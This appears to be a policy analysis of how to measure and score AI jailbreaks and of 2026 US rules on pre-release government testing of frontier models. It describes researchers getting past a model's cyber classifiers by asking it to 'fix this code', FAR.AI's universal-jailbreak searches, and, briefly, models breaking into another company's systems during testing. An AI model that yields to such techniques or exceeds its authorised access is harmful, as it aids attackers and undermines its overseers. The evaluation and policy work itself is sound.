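Capability gain is what a jailbroken model lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. One way to measure it is to subtract the success rate of the best alternative from that of the jailbroken model, when the user spends the same amount on each:

$$\text{gain}(B) = P_{\text{jailbroken}}(B) - P_{\text{best alternative}}(B)$$

Here *B* is the budget for each target and *P* is the chance of at least one success within that budget.

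The budget can change the answer completely. Suppose the jailbroken model finds a certain kind of flaw in 90% of attempts and the alternative finds it in 10%, and each attempt costs $5. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate for one attempt:

| Budget per target | Attempts | Jailbroken model | Best alternative | Capability gain |
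|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| $25 | 5 | Over 99% | 41% | 59 points |
| $100 | 20 | Over 99% | 88% | 12 points |

A tester who allows 20 attempts and reports only whether each model ever succeeded would probably conclude that both models can do the task. That conclusion is nearly right for an attacker who targets one company and can easily spend $100. But a criminal who spends $5 on each of 100 companies would expect 90 successes with the jailbroken model and ten with the alternative.

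The alternative model may also be cheaper. At 50 cents an attempt, an attacker could make ten attempts for $5 and would succeed 65% of the time, which cuts the gain on that budget from 80 points to 25. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing however many attempts the attacker pays for.

Estimates of the effort needed to reproduce a result with another model should include the time people spend checking its output. An attacker can see immediately if an exploit works, but a person has to read each report of a possible flaw to find out whether it is real. At a 10% success rate, twenty attempts produce about 18 failures that someone has to identify.

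A comparison with other models should also include the cost of finding the jailbreak, unless the jailbreak is already public. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Fable 5, for which the search found no universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok when only cyber requests are counted.

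Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models used normally, which is a stricter test of its argument than comparing it with jailbroken models. An attacker would not limit himself to normal use, so the best alternative to a jailbroken Fable 5 might be a jailbroken Grok.

Developers have not settled which baseline to compare a jailbreak's output against, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question. A jailbreak that gives an attacker far more help than a web search may give no more than last month's models. If developers always compare with last month's models, every jailbreak could score close to zero while attackers' tools improve steadily.

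### Finding a flaw and recognising one

A comparison can also understate a capability gain if testers give the models too much help. Suppose one of a program's 2,000 files contains a serious flaw, and two models each recognise it 90% of the time when a tester shows them that file. The two models then look equally good.

If each model searched the whole program, the stronger one would wrongly flag 0.5% of the files without flaws, producing about ten false alarms, and the weaker one would wrongly flag 5%, producing about 100. If an expert needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking takes about five hours for the stronger model and about 50 for the weaker one, a difference the single-file test would not have shown.

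Anthropic's first statement described Amazon's technique as asking the model to read "a specific codebase" and fix any flaws, as Cody (2026) notes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*. Anthropic's comparison with other models was fair for that task if it gave them the same code and instruction. They had an easier job if its staff pointed them to the flaws that Fable 5 had already found, and nothing Anthropic published shows which happened.

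Cody argues that the directive achieved little because GPT-5.5 offered "the same broad capability", and cites GPT-5.5's success on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. But broad capability is a poor guide to what a jailbreak added. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on that network and far better on ExploitBench, yet both models might find every flaw in Amazon's code. Measuring what the jailbreak added requires testing the models on the task it unlocked.

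### What a fair test would involve

Such a test would need unpublished flaws of several levels of difficulty, and the hardest should be ones that Mythos 5 can find but Opus 4.8 cannot. Even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration, so that task was too easy to show whether Fable 5 had an advantage.

Testers would then run the same tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | What it measures |
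|---|---|
| Fable 5 with an ordinary request | What any customer can get |
| Fable 5 with the jailbreak | What the jailbreak unlocks |
| Mythos 5 with an ordinary request | What the underlying model can do |
| The best rival models with an ordinary request | What attackers already have |

Subtracting the last result from the second gives the capability gain. Comparing the second with the third shows how much of the protected ability the jailbreak has released. Every model should start with the whole program, no hints and the same spending limit. The testers should count false alarms and repeat each task often enough that luck cannot explain the difference. They should also write down in advance what counts as success, and should not work for the developer.

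Anthropic ran part of such a test on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, when it introduced its access tiers for security professionals in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports five attempts at each of ten multistage attack challenges. With the public safeguards, the model completed none of the 50 attempts, because classifiers blocked each one at the first prompt. It completed four with the lighter safeguards for approved defenders and 34 with those for approved red teams.

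On this scale, a jailbreak that let a member of the public complete four of the 50 attempts instead of none would be a minor failure of the safeguards, and one that let him complete 34 would be an almost total failure. To calculate the capability gain, a tester would also need to know how many of the 50 attempts rival models could complete.

### What one gap says about the rest of the barrier

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. This reasoning did not require officials to believe that Amazon's results were dangerous in themselves. The administration had reports from both Amazon and another security researcher. It feared that Mythos's abilities would become available "to people who shouldn't have them", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

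In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while the company's previous best model wrote two in several hundred attempts, according to Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026). Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, told Hendrix (2026) in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and did especially well at writing working exploits, though he called the available tests "not fantastic". His letter described models of this class as "not uniquely good". That description is easier to defend for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

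Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from these abilities. A jailbreak that obtains very little may therefore still be a good reason to examine the safeguards. Anthropic's finding that Haiku 4.5 could match the output shows how little this jailbreak obtained, but not whether the same weakness could be used to obtain more.

Anthropic replied that the technique had not reached anything the safeguards were mainly meant to protect. As a safety margin, its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past them without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

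The company distinguishes minor, universal and narrow harmful jailbreaks. Minor ones stay inside the safety margin or occasionally reach something ambiguous, and narrow harmful ones unlock one specific harmful behaviour. The company classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The finding about vulnerabilities fits this account reasonably well. In early July, Anthropic published a fuller description of its classifiers, *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework*. It treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and high-risk if they cannot easily do so.

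The exploit demonstration fits less well because the same document lists developing exploits as high-risk, alongside breaking into systems and moving through a network, and makes no exception for exploits that other models could write. Amazon's technique produced code that demonstrated an attack, so by Anthropic's list it may have gone beyond the safety margin. Anthropic could answer that a script for testing a repair is normal defensive work, as Moussouris also argues. The code would settle the matter, but it is not public.

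A more serious problem with the safety-margin argument is that the same jailbreak might expose more dangerous capabilities if the user supplied harder code. Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards by asking Fable 5 to "fix this code", a request that looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's answers, so they might have stopped a more dangerous one. Anthropic reported that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether anyone had tried it on harder code.

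### How much a narrow jailbreak should worry officials

The answer depends on how often well-protected models also give way to narrow jailbreaks. Suppose that officials had thought there was a 10% chance of a serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and that researchers would find at least a narrow jailbreak within three days in 90% of such cases. If they would also find one in 60% of cases where the safeguards were sound, the discovery raises the chance of a serious weakness only to 14%:

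$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

If sound safeguards gave way to a narrow jailbreak only 10% of the time, finding one would raise the probability that the safeguards were unsound to 50%. These figures are invented for illustration. Anthropic thinks narrow jailbreaks are normal even in good systems. Officials who treated Amazon's report as alarming must have thought them rarer, or started with less confidence in the safeguards.

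Most of the technical evidence supports Anthropic on this point. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. If all safeguards have gaps, finding one means little, and the effort needed to find a useful one matters more.

FAR.AI tested four models for universal jailbreaks by combining more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques. It ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations against each model, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

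This is independent but limited evidence for Fable 5's safeguards. FAR.AI published it at the end of July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so it is weak evidence about the version that officials worried about in June. FAR.AI also used what it called a basic set of attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's test. A skilled attacker may therefore succeed even when a search of public techniques finds nothing that works.

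AI Frontiers also argues that a limited jailbreak can be dangerous if it is in a high-risk area, which is true of what Anthropic calls narrow harmful jailbreaks. For example, a jailbreak that reliably produced exploits for one common type of server could be very useful to an attacker trying to break into one bank, even if it didn't help with other kinds of cyberattack.

### A scale for jailbreaks

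The July draft of Anthropic's severity framework turns the four factors it had outlined in June into scores:

- **Capability gain** scores higher if the jailbreak helps experts as well as novices, and lower if an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many bad ones.
- **Breadth** scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponisation** scores higher the less effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs.
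- **Discoverability** gets full marks if the technique is public.

The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. In other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if a developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another.

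Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even with identical model behaviour, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four axes, each scored from zero to three. The capability gain score limits how high or low the final rating can be. A jailbreak scores three on this axis if the jailbroken model performs about as well as a model without safeguards. The forum stressed that a score of zero does not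 mean a jailbreak is harmless, and advised against relying on the framework during the comment period, which ran until 21 December.

Resilient Cyber compares these efforts with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities. The American cyber-defence agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines, because they do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Jailbreak scores could have a similar weakness, because the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Microsoft recommends in Business Standard's *Explained* that an incident be judged by its consequences and not by the technique alone.

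Resilient Cyber also objects to letting developers own a scale that rates their own products. Its author has a stake as a founding member of AIVSS, a rival scale from the software-security group OWASP. The objection is still reasonable, and moving the work from Anthropic to an industry body does not resolve it. With enough attempts and a helpful enough prompt, a developer that runs its own comparison can usually find some weaker model that completes the task, which would make the score zero.

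### Scoring the June case

Anthropic's July draft gives very different results for Amazon's jailbreak, depending on whose assumptions go into it:

| Axis | Anthropic's assumptions | Officials' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models give the same output | High, because the technique reaches Mythos 5's abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | Moderate or high, because it worked on several flaws and might work on many more |
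| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate, because the prompt was simple but the test scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Discoverability is hard to score because the draft's criteria can overlap. The draft gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and full marks to one so easy that it might as well be public. Amazon's technique fitted both descriptions on 12 June. After Moussouris published the wording three days later, only the higher score made sense.

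Officials might also have tried to use the draft's discretion to raise the level. One listed reason for raising it is that a problem has no quick fix, and Moussouris wrote that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak might have counted as a related finding. But the draft ends the scoring when the score is zero, so it is unclear whether assessors can then raise it.

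The result therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, which Anthropic scored by what the technique had produced, while officials worried about what it might produce next. A test on harder code could have narrowed this disagreement. If Fable 5 had found planted flaws that Opus 4.8 missed, the capability gain score could not have been zero. If it had found only what Opus 4.8 found, or if its classifiers had blocked the harder answers, officials would have had much less reason to fear that the technique led to Mythos 5's abilities.

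## Testing before release under the June 2026 executive order

Amazon's report reached the Treasury two days after Fable 5's public release, and officials acted on it about a day later. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let officials examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other outsiders get them. The order calls this voluntary, but critics argue that developers now need the government's permission in practice.

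### Why the order asks instead of requiring

Officials had considered stricter schemes in the spring. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made government review mandatory. A later draft was voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model.

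Trump abandoned that draft in May. One of Lawfare's sources said he "just hates regulation". Lawfare also reports fears that even a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead.

The final order cut the period to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change and a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

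### What the order says

In the text published by the White House, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber abilities reach a threshold set by the government. The order contains no number for this threshold, but gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set one, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. As Budd noted, reports that the centre had to stop publishing appeared soon after the order.

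The order then says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination". The phrase could mean that he sets the threshold, or that he decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as giving him both jobs.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify under the order's wording.

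Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the release to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model early, although news reports often say it comes before the public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days. For example, a developer that gives the government a model on 1 March could supply its partners on 31 March and the public some weeks later.

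The partners are supposed to use their head start to protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the partners.

A separate part of the order deals with the software flaws that such models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse must coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. Coordination could keep companies from searching the same program and sending its maintainers duplicate reports. The clearinghouse also addresses the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic described in May.

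The White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, around the time it finished its testing rules. According to The Next Web, Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities, which is also part of the clearinghouse's job, so the two may be the same project.

### From a developer's notice to a release

A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the order provides | What is not public |
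|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether a model is covered | It can ask while the model is still in development | Whom to contact and what to submit |
| The government measures the model's cyber abilities | A classified benchmark | The tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring |
| The NSA's director makes the decision | Agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | The threshold and the reasons for each decision |
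| The government examines the model | Up to 30 days' access, with protection for the developer's secrets | The terms of access and the findings |
| Trusted partners get the model | The developer and the government choose them together | The selection criteria |
| The developer releases the model to the public | No approval required | Whether officials objected or asked for changes |

The order does not explain how the government can measure a model before getting access to it. The developer might run the benchmark itself, but then it would see classified tasks. The developer might instead give officials an early version for a short test, but that version could be weaker than the final one.

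Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank the Abundance Institute, argued in a post that developers can refuse to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from classifying it (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He wrote that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice, the agency would struggle to assess an unreleased model without the developer's help. It could test a released model through an ordinary account, but the safeguards would still be on and might hide what the model can do.

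The order also has no step at which officials approve or reject a release. If they found on the 29th day that a model could break into banks, they would have to persuade the developer to hold it back or use some other legal power, as they did with Fable 5.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework, which sets out the detailed rules for the process, had been ready by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official replied that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

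Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they were largely working from memory.

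Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to these people, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

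The sources also said that during the 30 days the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who had done so. Several officials would take part in the review so that no single office would control it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed, but leaves the developer less time to fix a problem.

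The framework excludes open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order itself makes no such exception. On the day developers learned of the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion fits that policy, but it exempts the models that nobody can withdraw if a test finds a danger after release.

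The secrecy also affects some companies more than others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing would have to decide whether to join a framework they had not seen. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worried Washington was "quietly deciding who gets a head start". Companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework for now, so being uninformed would matter most to a small company about to catch up with the leaders.

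Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 9 September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. The White House said only that it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House had not released the document. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished, and it apparently remained so in early December.

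It is also unclear which companies have joined. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" the models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Does the voluntary scheme work as a licence?

Adam Conner, vice-president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system in a Lawfare article and makes his case more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government's actions together let it decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic on 12 June.

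Conner also accepts that the directive against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, if the government discloses its actions, the developer can challenge them in court and, perhaps, Congress can overrule them. He worries mainly about abuse. For example, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Critics on the right have similar concerns. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, said that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

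Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Conner calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of this promise.

The directive contradicted the spirit of the promise in section 3(c), but probably not its wording. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on export-control law when it restricted Anthropic's models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced to seek approval could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c).

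The scheme still differs from ordinary licensing because a developer can legally release a model without taking part. But a restaurant applying for a food licence can read the hygiene rules and can usually appeal a refusal, while a developer in this scheme can neither read the standards nor appeal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark gives the government the foundation for a mandatory system, even though section 3(c) rules one out for now.

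Conner's claim is mainly about how developers behave, so the best test is what they have done since June.

### Who asked for the limits on later models

OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family of models, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. It had planned to make the models generally available at once but gave them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the models the next day, 13 days after introducing them.

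Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them, and Stratfor that it had vetted them. If OpenAI's wording is complete, officials may only have received a list of names. The other two accounts imply that officials could have rejected some partners.

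OpenAI may have complied for reasons other than fear. Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and OpenAI could have expected goodwill or government business in return. But it had little enthusiasm for the arrangement, and said it did not want such arrangements to become the "long-term default". The timing also supports Conner's view, since export controls still covered Fable 5 when OpenAI agreed to wait.

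The case predates the framework, so it shows what informal requests could achieve but not how the August rules work. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals at the time as an "almost vibes-based system". He blamed the government for failing to hire experts and prepare.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. Forlini's report mentions no request to limit the model. Early access can therefore lead to an ordinary launch, though Google may have privately changed the model or its plans.

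**GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September, starting with selected organisations, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Astra was the first model to reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which gave the company its own reason for these limits. A company decision is therefore the more likely explanation, though the government may also have requested them.

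Google announced **Gemini 4 Argon** on 30 September and restricted access at first. It is unclear whether the government asked for this. Developers sometimes limit a launch for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of government pressure.

GPT-5.6 is therefore the only one of these four releases known to have been limited at the government's request. Officials delayed a major launch without a legal order, two weeks after they had used one against a competitor. This single case does not show that every developer now waits for approval, though a threat can be effective even when few cases are known, because a developer that expects trouble may change its plans before anyone asks. Anthropic had already promised the government expanded early access when the June controls ended.

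### The problem with a secret threshold

A developer may spend months preparing a model and sign contracts that depend on its release date. Without knowing the threshold, it cannot tell when planning the release whether to allow an extra month for government testing. The order partly solves this by letting developers ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. But the answer applies only to that model, and it comes after the developer has spent much of the model's development budget.

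Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats companies equally. They would not know, for example, if one company's model faced a review after scoring 60 on the benchmark while a competitor's model scored 65 and faced none.

Chance could also decide borderline cases. Suppose that the NSA covers any model that completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% should fall below that line, but it would still reach five successes more than a third of the time:

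$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{10-k} \approx 0.37$$

A model with a true rate of 60% would miss the threshold about 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any benchmark with few attempts has the same problem. A developer would need to know the number of attempts, not just the result, to tell whether it had grounds to object or ask for more attempts.

The usual objection to a public threshold is that developers could train a model to score just below it. If the training really made the model worse at hacking, the government would achieve part of its aim. The greater danger is that a model could fail the known test tasks but keep the same ability on others. Foreign governments could also learn from a published benchmark which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

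These are stronger reasons for hiding the tasks than for hiding everything about the threshold, because the government could describe the threshold without revealing the tasks. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to check whether to expect a review. The government would update the screen as models changed.

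A screen based on computing power would predict hacking ability as poorly as the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold did. But a rough measure does less harm if the government uses it only to decide which developers must talk to it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would lose some time, and the classified tests could then show that the model was harmless. A small model with unusual hacking skill could still fall below a computing threshold, so the screen would also need some measure of capability. Developers could try to manipulate their results on that measure, though they would not know which tasks the NSA would use if it tested the model anyway.

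### Proposals for outside checks, and changes by December

The Federation of American Scientists' main proposal is to have federally funded research centres check the NSA's work, which would keep the threshold secret while letting more experts examine it. Besides MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. It compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after outside assessors examine them.

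The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, though, which includes the NSA. They might be more likely to catch a technical mistake than to accuse an important customer of favouritism. The proposal would therefore do more to improve the benchmark than to prevent the abuses that Conner and Londoño fear.

The federation's other proposal addresses favouritism more directly. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the work each partner does. A regional electricity company could check whether it qualified, and Congress could ask why a qualifying company had been left out. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models.

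Other critics want more information about incidents. Axios reported that the framework had no procedure for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model caused harm, even though OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during testing in July. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. In the United States, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives such a report, and another bill would require independent audits and security tests.

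Separately from the order, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could independently check these companies' safety claims. But the accord concerns the companies' own controls, so it does not reveal the NSA's threshold or give developers a way to challenge the agency's decisions.

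In October Trump also created a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to examine AI's risks and the federal government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the task force has 120 days to finish its report, which would make it due around the beginning of February 2027.

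## Whether restricting access achieves its purpose

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them. The June directive gave them 18 days, but for most of that time defenders could not use the two models either.

### The case for holding a model back

If defenders have a model like Mythos several months before attackers do, they can fix many of the flaws it would reveal. Matthew Ferren, who used to write cyber strategy at the Defense Department, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that this was the administration's plan after Mythos Preview appeared. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies warned in August of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". They included Anthropic and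 OpenAI, which sell the tools defenders would use.

Some effects of a release are permanent. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in an evening, but it could not take back an exploit the model had written, or answers that a competitor had used to train its own model. If thieves copied the weights, nobody could withdraw the model. Officials who wait for proof of harm may therefore act too late.

Critics often compare the directive with the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which failed because strong encryption was available worldwide. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out two differences. A developer can cut off a hosted model, and even someone who stole the weights would usually need a data centre to run them. Cody's objection that a trained model is a file anyone can send in seconds is a good argument about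 open-weight models, but Anthropic's customers never receive the file. Neither difference offers much protection against a hostile state, which can afford a data centre and download open-weight models as they improve.

### What 18 days could buy

UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, so the 18-day suspension lasted between a twelfth and a seventh of that lead. Ferren cites estimates that China's best models are 3 to 8 months behind. Even if the gap was 3 months, the suspension lasted a fifth of it.

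The value of a lead also depends on who has the model while it lasts. Suppose that a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, that defenders with the model can repair 150 a month, and that attackers will get an equivalent in five months. One flaw that attackers can find for one month counts as one "flaw-month" of exposure:

| Who has the model for the five months | Flaws left when attackers get a model | Total exposure |
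|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000, on the first day | About 3,300 flaw-months |
| Nobody | 1,000, after five months | About 3,300 flaw-months |
| Defenders only | 250 | About 210 flaw-months |
| Defenders only, but without it for 18 days | About 340 | About 380 flaw-months |

In this example, withdrawing the model from everyone delays the exposure without reducing it. Giving only defenders access removes most of the exposure, but interrupting that access for 18 days nearly doubles the exposure that remains.

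The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that defenders can't make progress without the model. Anthropic had reported in May that fixing flaws was already taking longer than finding them. Maintainers with a backlog of known flaws could keep fixing them during the suspension, so a short pause for everyone could still have done some good.

Defenders also lost less in June than the example suggests. Fable 5 normally passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days and was at best somewhat more capable than Mythos Preview, which the directive did not name. Attackers lost little too, since they could still use GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and any open-weight model. The suspension probably had a small effect on security in either direction, and more of its harm came from the disruption and from what other governments learned about relying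 on American models.

### The specialists' letter

In an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, security specialists asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the directive. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that Amazon's technique had only enabled secure code review, that Chinese open-weight models were just months behind, and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private. They accepted that the government might regulate AI, but wanted it to use scientific evidence and restrict no more than public safety required.

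Many signatories regularly used other models to audit software, according to the Associated Press. This put them in a good position to judge whether defenders had substitutes. They were less able to judge the jailbreak, because most had not read Amazon's report. Many also worked for companies that sell security products and had a commercial interest in keeping the best models available.

Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". Calling Mythos unexceptional is at least in tension with warning that its loss would seriously weaken defenders. A small advantage can matter to a team that checks millions of lines of code, but it would help an attacker too. Korman also noted that Project Glasswing already kept Mythos from most defenders. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the directive, criticised some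 signatories for playing down a threat they had earlier emphasised.

Ferren's argument against the directive applies whether or not Mythos is exceptional. He wants as many defenders as possible to have such models, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way", because China will eventually have its own. He compares this with open-source software and bug bounties, where openness reveals flaws but also gets them fixed. The comparison works best for software that updates itself. A hospital that installs updates once a year could be worse off, because attackers can learn about a flaw from the published fix before the hospital installs it.

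Ferren does support tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips and measures against distillation. He also wants the government to pay for defenders' access if developers stop subsidising it, which he thinks is likely once they have shareholders to satisfy.

### How supporters defended the order

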